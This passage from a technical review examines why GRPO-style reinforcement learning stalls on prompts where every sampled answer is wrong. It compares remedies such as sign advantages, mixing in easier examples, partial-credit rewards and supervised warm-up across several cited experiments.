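If so, the share of groups that were unanimous was 80%, not 90%. The 90% figure comes from treating noisy estimates as true success rates and then accounting for sampling a second time. A question with a true success rate of 0.3 gets two wrong answers 49% of the time, and its estimated success rate is then 0. With two answers per prompt, this mistake halves the estimated share of mixed groups on average, here from 20% to 10%.

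The main point still holds after the correction, because 80% is far above 56%. The difference implies that success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper says the model never solves the questions in the 57.5%, but two wrong answers aren't enough to show that. If 80% of questions had success rates of exactly 0 or 1, at least 80% of groups would be unanimous at any group size. In the run with groups of four, only 69% were unanimous, even though the model barely improved.

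The corrected spread also allows a rough estimate of how often larger groups are unanimous. A beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1) with the same mean and variance predicts that 64% of groups are unanimous at G = 4, fairly close to the 69% in the log, and 51% at G = 8. The paper doesn't report a measured share for groups of eight, which would test its explanation most directly.

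### Learning from groups that are all wrong

The paper's proposed remedy is to stop comparing answers with their own group. Its "sign" advantage is

Aᵢ = 2rᵢ − 1

so every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong answer gets −1. This amounts to comparing each reward with a fixed reference of 0.5. When all four answers are wrong, the update lowers the probability of all four.

It isn't obvious that this helps, since the model could simply switch to other wrong answers. On average, though, it raises the success rate. The expected score of a wrong answer, S₋, points in the direction that makes wrong answers as a whole more likely. Since the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, it is

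S₋ = −(gradient of p)/(1 − p)

In an all-wrong group the expected update is −S₋, which points the same way as the gradient of p. Multiplying by the chance of an all-wrong group, (1 − p)ᴳ, gives its average contribution:

(1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ × gradient of p

This is also the gradient of pass@G divided by G. He et al. prove a similar result for the invented rewards they add to all-wrong groups.

The sign advantage still gives a weak gradient on very hard prompts. Averaged over all groups, its update is exactly twice the gradient of p, which is tiny when p is tiny. It also loses the contrast between right and wrong answers. When nearly all the model's answers are wrong, the average wrong answer is much like the average answer, so most of the updates from all-wrong groups cancel out over time, but each one still moves the weights and adds noise.

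In the GSM8K experiment, the benefit was much larger than the cost:

| Advantage | Group size | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| Sign | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| Sign | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

The noise may show up as variation between seeds. With groups of four, the standard deviation between seeds was 8.6 points for the sign advantage and 1.2 for GRPO. With groups of eight, one sign run reached 93.6%, and excluding it reduces the sign advantage's mean lead over GRPO from 4.1 points to 2.2. The paper also reports scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for three models from each method trained with groups of eight. The sign models scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the GRPO models all scored between 32% and 33%.

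The paper argues that the sign advantage does better because it gets an update from every group, not because its updates are larger on average. Its evidence is a third method that gives each answer in an all-wrong group of four an advantage of only −1/4. At a success rate of 0.25, this method's expected update is smaller than GRPO's (1.02 times the gradient of p, compared with 1.43), but it reached 45.9% accuracy. That calculation assumes every prompt has the same success rate, which can mislead for the reason given in the Jensen argument. But the third method's expected update is also smaller for prompts with success rates close to 0, where the multiples are 1.25 and 1.5. Average update size therefore doesn't explain the ranking, though this doesn't show what the models were learning from the extra groups.

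### What else changed between groups of four and eight

The jump from 28.4% to 81.7% can't be attributed to group size alone, because two other settings also changed. The maximum answer length during training fell from 256 tokens to 192, and gradient accumulation, the number of batches processed before each weight update, rose from 4 to 8. If each batch held one group, as 800 logged groups in 200 updates suggest, the runs with larger groups trained on twice as many questions and four times as many answers. The paper discloses both changes and presents the runs with groups of eight mainly as a comparison between GRPO and the sign advantage at the same group size.

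More data per update makes each update less noisy, which could matter a lot when an average update has only 1.2 mixed groups. The shorter limit could hurt, because it cuts off more answers at first and so lowers the success rate, or it could help, because it rewards the model more strongly for being brief.

The drop in unanimous groups probably doesn't fully explain GRPO's larger gain. In the beta estimate, going from groups of four to groups of eight raises the share of mixed groups from 36% to 49%. Doubling the group size can at most double that share for a given model, whatever the spread of success rates. The expected signal grows by a factor of √7/√3, or about 1.5, on very hard prompts and by less on easier ones. Small advantages compound during training, but GRPO's total gain grew far more, from 2.9 points to 56.2.

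### Was the model bad at mathematics?

The starting score of 25.5% is suspiciously low. An appendix to the same paper reports that the untrained model had a pass@1 of 81.4% on 200 GSM8K test questions, with up to 512 tokens per answer. Those answers were sampled at random instead of greedily, but random sampling doesn't normally triple a model's accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B could evidently solve most of these questions before training began.

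The 256-token limit on answers is one likely reason for the low score. By default, Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they answer, according to Qwen's model card. The paper doesn't specify whether this setting was on. If it was, the model could often have reached the limit before giving its answer, and the checker would have marked it wrong.

Formatting is another possibility. In the greedy test, the checker looked for the final answer after four hash signs, as in GSM8K's own solutions. A correct answer presented differently would also get 0. The paper doesn't give the length limit for this test or separate unfinished and misformatted answers from mathematical mistakes, so the size of each effect is unknown.

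The unanimous groups are still real, because GRPO uses only the checker's marks. In the logged sign run, the average reward started at 0.21, so the success rate under training conditions really was low.

Every question requires the model to finish within the length limit and mark the final answer correctly in its response. If a few mixed groups teach the model to do this, its success rate can rise on thousands of questions, including ones whose own groups were all wrong. That would help explain how GRPO with groups of eight could reach 81.7% in 200 steps, almost exactly what the untrained model scored with a higher length limit. Learning to solve unfamiliar problems would probably be slower.

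The sign method's advantage also shrinks when answers can be longer. In the 512-token test, the model trained with GRPO in groups of four scored 85.3% and the sign model scored 93.2%, a gap of 7.9 points compared with 45.4 in the main results. The test used only one trained model per method, but it suggests that most of the larger gap was not due to a difference in mathematical ability.

### Group size in other experiments

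Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) found in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* that GRPO can learn well with small groups. They trained three models on GSM8K with groups of four and 16, using two seeds, and tested them on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. DeepSeek-7B started at 25.6%, about the same as Qwen3.5-9B's greedy score on GSM8K, and reached 40.3% with groups of four but 30.8% with groups of 16. Nemotron-4B started at 9.1% and reached about 20% with either size. The researchers added other reward functions because correct answers were sparse, so some groups with no correct answers could still produce an update. Even so, groups of four don't always fail when initial accuracy is low.

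Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, used binary rewards and tried more group sizes. They measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, most of them much harder than GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 16.2% and reached 28.2% with groups of two, 31.3% with four, 32.1% with eight and 34.0% with 16. Groups of two were enough for most of the improvement, and going from four to eight added only 0.8 percentage points.

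Group size mattered far more for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started at only 3.4%. It reached 5.6% with groups of five and 21.2% with groups of 16, as the formulas predict for a model that rarely succeeds. This difference is better evidence for the effect of group size than the jump in the Qwen3.5-9B experiment, although the low starting score could again partly reflect formatting.

### Do unanimous groups predict poor results?

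Zhang and colleagues also compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. For each version, they recorded the share of training problems for which every sampled answer was wrong, and the test score relative to that of the better version. The correlation between these two measures was −0.86, so the version with more of these problems tended to have lower test scores.

That correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups caused the worse scores. A better model gets every answer wrong on fewer problems, so the cause could run the other way. Successive checkpoints from one run are also very similar. With only two versions, any other difference between them could produce the same pattern.

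He and colleagues reduced the problem of reverse causation by measuring the share of unanimous groups in the first 100 steps and accuracy at the end. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, that share had a correlation of −0.79 with final accuracy on MATH-500. But stronger models tend to have fewer unanimous groups and higher final scores whether or not one causes the other.

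Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the share of unanimous groups from 46% to 8%. But accuracy did not keep rising as unanimous groups became rarer. It peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. More random answers disagree more often, but they also contain more mistakes.

The experiment with invented rewards is stronger causal evidence because it changed how training used unanimous groups, in which the answers were all right or all wrong, without changing how the model sampled its answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose to 67.2% when the method covered both kinds of group, higher than when it covered either kind alone.

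## Starting from zero: a path-finding task no sample solves

The models in the experiments so far all got some answers right before GRPO began. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a path-finding task to study a model that starts with none right. The model learned nothing from hard examples alone, even with methods meant for rare rewards. It learned to solve them once the training set also contained easier examples, although its success rate on the hard ones still started at zero.

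### The star-graph task

A star graph has a central node with several branches, each a simple chain of nodes. The model sees a shuffled list of connections, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The paper's sample prompt lists these six:

81,252 97,124 285,182 97,285 97,81 124,199

The source is 97 and the destination is 252. Node 97 connects to 124, 285 and 81, but only 81 leads to 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. The checker gives 1 for exactly this path and 0 for anything else.

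This graph has three branches of three nodes each, counting the centre. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, with 90 connections in total. A model that searches outwards from the centre may follow a branch for nine steps before finding that it ends at the wrong node. Tracing back from the destination avoids these dead ends, because each node has only one neighbour nearer the centre, but it still takes nine correct lookups in a row. The task needs no outside knowledge, and the researchers can set its difficulty exactly.

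The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with Dr. GRPO on five rollouts per graph for at most 1,000 updates or 24 hours. On the hard graphs, no rollout earned a reward, and accuracy on new graphs stayed at zero. On graphs with three branches of length three, the model started near 20% accuracy and learned to solve the task. If each of these smaller graphs had a 20% success rate, about 67% of groups of five would contain both right and wrong answers.

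Supervised warm-up is an obvious remedy. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention in a blog post that it helped on this task, but they excluded it to see what reinforcement learning could do without example solutions.

### Why three methods for rare rewards also failed

The researchers tried three other methods, and all of them solved the small graphs but stayed at zero on the hard ones.

VinePPO gives separate credit to each step of an answer. It samples three continuations from just before a step and three from just after it, and compares how many succeed. If one of the three from before the step succeeds and two of the three from after it succeed, the step's advantage is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. On the small graphs, VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. On the hard graphs, every continuation failed, so every step's advantage was 0 − 0 = 0. Running VinePPO about five times as long as Dr. GRPO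 made no difference.

Progress Rewards uses a separate model, the prover, to write the continuations. A capable prover can finish answers that the policy model can't, so steps can earn credit before the policy model ever succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers, with about 65% and 85% accuracy on the hard graphs. These gave nonzero credit to roughly 50% and 60% of steps, but the policy model still never solved a hard graph, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were poorly matched to the policy model. A step that helps the prover may be useless to a model that can't finish the solution.

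Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains a model to get at least one of N answers right, which should encourage variety. If f is the model's failure rate on a prompt, the method gives each answer one of these weights:

- correct answers: N f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)
- wrong answers: −N(1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N)

When every answer is wrong, only the negative weights apply, so each update just lowers the probability of what the model wrote. On graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO can learn, this method made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty early in training kept the model stable, but its success rate stayed at zero.

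The researchers blame weights that grow very large as f approaches 1, but by their own formulas only the weight on correct answers grows this way. With N = 8, the value they used, the weight on wrong answers stays between 7 and 8 in magnitude. More likely, there were too few correct answers to balance the negative updates. The sign advantage also lowers the probability of every answer in an all-wrong group, but Qwen3.5-9B had correct answers in other groups to learn from.

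### Adding easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data. They mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of easier ones:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Training reward | Hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | not stuck | learned |
| Two branches of length five | stuck near 0.5 | not learned |
| Five branches of length two | stuck near 0.5 | not learned |
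| All three kinds, in equal shares with the hard graphs | reached 1.0 | learned |

The model's written reasoning suggests why two of the mixtures failed. After training with two-branch graphs, it often explored only two branches and then answered, which isn't enough when there are ten. Graphs with branches of length two are easier still. If the length includes the centre, as in the sample prompt, the answer is just the source followed by the destination. The model solved them by looking up a connection, and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. Like the hard graphs, graphs with five branches of length five require the model both to follow a long branch and to try another when that one fails.

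A model that solved every easy graph and no hard ones would get an average reward of 0.5. Half its groups would then contain only right answers and the other half only wrong ones, so learning would stop.

Average initial accuracy is a poor predictor of which mixtures work here. The two-branch graphs and the short-branch graphs are easier than the five-by-five graphs, so the mixtures that failed probably started with higher average accuracy than the one that worked.

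One prover trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, yet it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. This gives a rough idea of how much the model could transfer from easier graphs to hard ones. The prover with 85% accuracy had trained on both kinds. Much of the model's improvement on hard graphs could therefore have come from learning to solve the easier ones.

### How success on one prompt helps another

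Because all prompts share the same weights, an update from an easy prompt also changes the model's answers to a hard one, and the formulas for a single prompt show when this helps. Let D be the score difference S₊ − S₋, which is the gradient of the log-odds of success. For an easy prompt with success rate p_e, the expected Dr. GRPO update is proportional to p_e(1 − p_e)D_e. After a small step of size η, the log-odds of success on the hard prompt change by about

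η × p_e(1 − p_e) × (D_e · D_h)

The dot product D_e · D_h is positive if the changes that help on the easy prompt also help on the hard one. The hard prompt's success rate doesn't appear in the formula, so its log-odds can rise steadily while every sample in its groups is still wrong. To go from a success rate of one in a million to one in ten, the log-odds must increase by 11.6, and updates from other prompts can supply all of that increase.

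If the dot product is zero, training on the easy prompt doesn't help with the hard one, and if it is negative, that training makes the hard prompt harder. The hard prompt also has to start producing mixed groups before the model masters the easy one, because p_e(1 − p_e) shrinks towards zero as that happens.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that easier examples can be essential in a similar task. A very simple transformer is given two chains of n nodes and a starting node, and has to reach the end of the chain that contains the starting node. If a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end, the model learns to follow the chain in time proportional to n². (The theorem also restricts where the other examples can start, but the researchers think this restriction is unnecessary.) If every example starts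 at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model barely changes until it has trained for a time exponential in n.

In the hard version of this task, an untrained model's success rate is near 50% rather than near zero, because the model jumps between the two chains so often that it is almost equally likely to end on either. Most groups would contain both right and wrong answers, but the right ones are mostly luck, so S₊ − S₋ is tiny and there is almost no useful gradient. A middling initial accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee learning.

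Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, where harder problems need more steps. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty, while training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. Including simple problems still helped when they kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed.

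### When easier problems get in the way

In both of these tasks, the easy and hard examples need nearly the same procedure. Competition mathematics is more varied, and the results there are much less encouraging. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They trained on 256 of these, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first but levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. Mixing in even easier problems, which the model solved about 60% of the time, left still fewer hard problems solved.

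The researchers attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards, which hinders learning everywhere else. To illustrate it, they trained on just one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. For a closely related easy problem, the paper's main text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes a slowdown. The related and unrelated problems had similar initial success rates, so something else must explain their different effects, such as how well their updates align with those of the hard problem.

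Qu and colleagues had more success when they made the hard problem itself easier by adding the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt. They chose the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once, and trained on equal numbers of prompts with and without this help. The share of hard problems the model could solve in eight attempts without help was then about 13% higher than with the ordinary mixtures. The learning may have carried over because a problem with its first steps filled in is about as close to the original as an easier problem can be. This approach requires a written solution, but the model isn't trained to imitate it.

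### Partial credit for programs

VinePPO and Progress Rewards both measure progress by whether an attempt eventually reaches the right answer. Some checkers can measure progress directly. For example, a program usually has to pass several tests, and one that passes six out of ten is a better starting point than one that passes three, even though both get a binary reward of 0.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems. In one family of problems, HAS, the model uses an invented language to write programs that sort robots carrying coloured tape. A typical program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO with a binary reward made no progress.

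The researchers then rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed, so that programs in the same group could earn different rewards. The average reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but almost no programs passed every test. Training with partial credit can stall like this because a crude program may score fairly well. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests where accepting is correct.

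Switching back to the binary reward after those 100 steps allowed the model to learn the task. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved nearly all the problems in the family. The warm-up had apparently made full solutions just common enough for the model to learn from the binary reward, although it had not taught the model to solve the problems.

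Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking" and interpret it as the moment the model discovered the key strategy. A sudden discovery is possible, but the equations for a single prompt produce a similar curve without one. In those equations, with groups of eight, a success rate that rises from 0.001 to 0.5 stays below 0.01 for about 89% of that time. The shape of the curve alone is therefore not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

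The same warm-up also helps when the model occasionally writes a correct program. On the REGEX family, 100 steps of partial credit led to faster and steadier learning than using the binary reward throughout. The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family, where the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, but no program passed them all.

Easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if they taught the right skill. As with the star graphs, this mattered more than how easy the problems were. The researchers first trained the model on basic problems, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. Training on the REGEX family, which involves recognising patterns of colours, led to near-complete success on HAS. Training on COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, left the model stuck at a low success rate.

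### Partial credit for finding a viewpoint

A reward can vary a lot within groups and still reinforce the wrong behavior. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target image. The model could choose from nine actions, such as moving forward, turning or stopping, and succeeded only if it stopped at exactly the right position and angle. They compared two reward designs without supervised warm-up.

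One reward design scored whole attempts in the simulator. The model earned credit whenever it got closer to the target than it had been before, plus 1 for stopping at the target. It received a penalty of 0.5 for stopping anywhere else and a small penalty for every action. The untrained model succeeded on none of 500 test tasks, and GRPO with this reward raised its success rate to 26.2%. Two failed attempts could earn different rewards if one got closer to the target, so an initial success rate of zero did not prevent learning.

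The other design scored single actions. The model saw a situation from an expert's route and earned 1 for choosing the expert's next action, or 0.1 for a different action in the correct format. An untrained model can quite often pick the right action by chance, so this reward is much easier to earn than one for completing the task. Still, success on the full task rose only from 2.8% to 3.6% (14 tasks to 18), and a difference that small could easily be chance.

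Errors add up over a long route, and the expert's examples don't show how to recover from them. In a related run that did start with supervised fine-tuning, the trained model matched the expert's action 72% of the time but completed only 9.4% of the tasks.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The model trained on whole attempts could see all its earlier views, while the other saw only its current view and a list of recent actions. The first also practised in the simulator, where it had to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Still, Li and colleagues show that a model with no initial successes can learn from a reward for getting closer, and that frequent rewards don't help much if earning them doesn't lead to completing the task.

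### How low is an observed zero?

Most of these experiments started from an observed success rate of zero, but the true rate may have been higher. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, which is about 3/N for large N.

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible p | Chance of a success in a new group of eight at that p |
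|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 95% |
| 16 | 17% | 78% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.24% |

One all-wrong group is therefore very weak evidence that a model can't solve a prompt. Even after 128 failures, the model's success rate could be high enough that about one in six groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers. This may be why Qu and colleagues saw some progress when they trained only on problems with 128 failures. With enough training, the model began to produce correct answers to about 6% of these problems.

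The distinction also affects how to judge methods that try to get correct answers from prompts whose samples were all wrong. In *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, Ding (2026) took groups of 16 wrong answers and briefly trained a small add-on to the model on the correct solutions. When the model sampled the same prompts again with the add-on, about 43% of the groups had at least one correct answer, although only 5.8% of the new answers were correct. Some of those groups could have succeeded without the add-on. A prompt with a 5% success rate produces 16 wrong answers 44% of the time, and a second group of 16 then has a 56% chance of containing a correct one. Ding didn't resample the failed groups with the unmodified model, so it is unclear how much the add-on contributed.

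The evidence for a very low success rate is much stronger for the hard star graphs. Without any rewards, only the KL penalty could have changed the model, and it has no effect while the model is identical to its reference copy. The model should therefore have stayed practically the same throughout the run, so all its failures are evidence about the same success rate. If the run completed 1,000 updates with at least 32 rollouts each, it produced at least 32,000 failures, and the average success rate was probably below 0.01%. A few individual graphs could still have had higher rates.

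Even that doesn't prove that the model's accuracy is exactly zero. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so any answer within the length limit has some chance of appearing unless the sampling settings rule it out. Prakash and Buvanesh excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 0.1% of the probability at each step, so the model could never produce an answer that needed one of them.

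An extremely low success rate is practically as bad for training as zero. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per step. If one program in ten million were correct, the first success would take about 13,000 steps on average.

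## The first evidence for supervised warm-up: T5 and GPT-2 in 2023

Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left supervised warm-up out of their star-graph experiments. Razin, Zhou and colleagues made an influential argument for including it in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, published in October 2023, a few months before GRPO appeared. They used PPO on models that are tiny by today's standards, and most of their rewards fell along a scale instead of being just 0 or 1.

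Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) had already found that warm-up helped. On GRUE, the benchmark of text-writing tasks they introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. With both, a model of 220 million parameters beat one of 3 billion that had only supervised training. Razin and colleagues suggested that warm-up helped because, on many prompts, all the answers the pretrained model was likely to write earned about the same poor reward, which left reinforcement learning with almost no gradient.

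### A ceiling on the gradient

Let V(x) be the expected reward on a prompt x, and STD(x) the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is

‖gradient of V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ × STD(x)^(2/3)

where L is the maximum answer length in tokens and γ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw token scores. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If nearly all the probability lies on answers with the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however poor that reward is.

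The proof splits the answers by how far their reward lies from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, answers further away than a cutoff c have a total probability of at most STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ × STD²/c² to the gradient. The other answers may be very probable, but their rewards are so close to the average that they contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c to STD^(2/3) makes both terms multiples of STD^(2/3), and their sum is the ceiling.

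The power of 2/3 makes the theorem weaker than necessary. Under the same assumptions, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used to bound GRPO's update gives a bound of 2Lγ × STD, which is always lower because STD can't exceed 1. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also derives a power of one for GRPO's update with binary rewards, consistent with the exact formula that Bay and Yearick proved.

With binary rewards, the 2023 theorem's upper bound on the gradient is 34% as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5, while the factor p(1 − p) in the true gradient is only 4% as large. The theorem therefore correctly predicts a small gradient but understates how small it gets.

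Razin and colleagues proved that the same ceiling holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates, while the policy model is still the version that sampled the answers. Supervised training has no such ceiling, because it maximises the log-probability of a reference answer, and the gradient of that log-probability doesn't have to shrink when the answer is improbable.

### Prompts with flat rewards in GRUE

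To see how common such prompts are, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,000 training prompts in each of seven GRUE tasks. They used GPT-2 for dialogue and for continuing film reviews, and T5-base for the other five. For the film-review task (IMDB), the reward came from a sentiment classifier. For the other six, it was based on overlap with a reference text, using standard measures such as ROUGE and BLEU.

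Three of the seven tasks had many prompts whose rewards were low on average and almost identical: NarrativeQA (answering questions about stories), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence that uses given concepts). The pretrained model often continued the prompt instead of doing the task. None of these continuations resembled the reference, so they all scored about equally badly.

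The next table shows the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much its average reward changed during training. A high correlation means that prompts with a lower initial standard deviation tended to change less.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.18 | 0.07 |
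| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, reinforcement learning left rewards on the flat prompts mostly unchanged, while supervised training changed them almost as much as rewards on the other prompts. On IMDB, most flat prompts already had a high reward, so neither method had much to improve. This is why the comparison between methods matters more than the correlation itself. The result for CommonGen is weak, even though it was one of the three tasks with many flat prompts.

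Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised training on tasks where more prompts were flat. On NarrativeQA, its average training reward was 0.102, slightly below the pretrained model's 0.110, while supervised training reached 0.493. On IMDB, reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than supervised training, with 0.890 against 0.880.

Seven tasks can't establish the cause, because they differ in many other ways. Most of these rewards measure overlap with reference texts, and supervised training has an advantage because it teaches the model to copy those same texts. PPO might also have failed because it never sampled a good answer, rather than because the expected gradient was small.

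### Training with the exact gradient

In the controlled experiments, Razin and colleagues calculated the expected gradient exactly instead of sampling answers. They chose classification tasks with at most ten possible answers so they could check the reward of every one. They trained three small networks, one each on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and pairs of sentences (STS-B).

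They first taught each network several labels per example, five for the images and three for the sentence pairs, until it spread its probability about evenly over them. Then they chose one label as correct and gave it a reward of 1, and gave every other label −1. For 90% of the examples, the correct label was one of those the network had been taught, so the success rate started at about 20% for images and 33% for sentence pairs. For the other 10%, it was a label the network had learned to avoid, so the success rate started near zero.

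Reinforcement learning reached a high reward on the 90%, but not on the rest, even after 5,000 passes through the data. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum on both. Because this experiment used no sampling, missed samples can't be the only reason that reinforcement learning fails from a low start.

The stall occurred with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, and was worse with plain gradient descent. It also persisted when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, which gave the hard examples a fairly high average reward from the start.

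Both methods had the same information in these experiments, since each knew which label was correct. What differed was the objective. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 maximises p, and supervised training on a single correct label maximises ln p, whose gradient is

gradient of ln p = (gradient of p)/p

On any one example, the two methods push the network in the same direction, but the supervised push is 1,000 times larger when p = 0.001.

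*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to change the objective of reinforcement learning. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, ordinary policy-gradient training with a binary reward made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image, while supervised training improved steadily. The paper's method, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but then divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched supervised training without seeing the labels.

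On a very hard prompt, MaxRL's expected update is about G − 1 times the true gradient, compared with √(G − 1) times for GRPO. With a group size G of 16, those factors are 15 and 3.9. So part of the stall comes from the choice of objective rather than from learning from samples itself. But an all-wrong group still gives MaxRL no update. Before an experiment on mazes, the researchers gave their model a brief supervised warm-up so that its success rate wouldn't start at zero.

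### How much longer a low start takes

Razin and colleagues also worked out training times for a simplified case. The model is linear, learning one example has no effect on the others, all wrong labels start out equally likely, and training takes very small steps along the exact gradient. The time until the correct label becomes the most probable is then

- at least of order 1/STD² for reinforcement learning
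- at most of order ln(1/STD) for supervised training

With rewards of 1 and −1, STD² is 4p(1 − p). For small p, reinforcement learning therefore takes time of order 1/p, and supervised training takes time of order ln(1/p). Using rewards of 0 and 1 instead changes only the constants. According to the exact times in the proof, lowering the initial success rate from 1% to 0.1% with ten labels makes reinforcement learning take 10.5 times as long, but supervised training only 1.9 times as long.

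This is close to what the one-weight logistic model gave for Dr. GRPO, where the same change multiplied the escape time by about 9.

### A short warm-up on NarrativeQA

If flat prompts are the obstacle, supervised training before reinforcement learning should remove it by making better answers likely enough for the model to sample. The next table gives average training rewards for the three tasks with many flat prompts.

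| Task | Pretrained | Reinforcement learning only | Supervised only | Warm-up, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.493 | 0.537 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.342 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.265 |

On NarrativeQA, warm-up raised the final reward from 0.101 to 0.537. Supervised training alone reached 0.493, so it accounted for most of the gain. Reinforcement learning then added about 0.04 on each task, less on new examples, and nothing on ToTTo's validation set. These comparisons show that supervised training works well on GRUE, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes the later reinforcement learning more effective.

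A much shorter warm-up gives better evidence. The researchers cut it to 40% of the training steps and 1% of the NarrativeQA examples. Before reinforcement learning, the resulting model scored noticeably worse than the one with the full warm-up, but afterward it reached 96% of that model's reward. Reinforcement learning alone reached a reward of 0.101, so the shorter warm-up kept about 95% of the full warm-up's improvement over that baseline.

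After the short warm-up, reinforcement learning produced a substantial part of the improvement, which it had failed to do from the pretrained model. Far fewer prompts had almost no variation in reward, as the explanation predicts. This doesn't prove that variation was the only thing that mattered, because even a few supervised examples also teach the model what an answer should look like.

### Why larger steps and more randomness didn't help

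Warm-up needs example answers, so it would be convenient if a change of settings could replace it. Razin and colleagues tried three such changes on NarrativeQA, each at three strengths:

| Change to reinforcement learning | Training reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
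| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised warm-up | 0.537 |

All nine settings did worse than the default, and the same happened on ToTTo and CommonGen.

A higher learning rate multiplies every prompt's contribution to the update by the same factor. A flat prompt that supplied a thousandth of the update still supplies a thousandth, while the steps for other prompts may become too large for stable training. Supervised training increases the contribution most where p is smallest, which no single learning rate can do. The smallest learning-rate increase tested was tenfold, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from a smaller increase.

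Raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus (extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens) makes answers more varied, but mostly by adding new wrong ones. T5 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and nearly all of those tokens are wrong at any given point. Rewards may then vary a little more, but the gradient won't necessarily point towards good answers.

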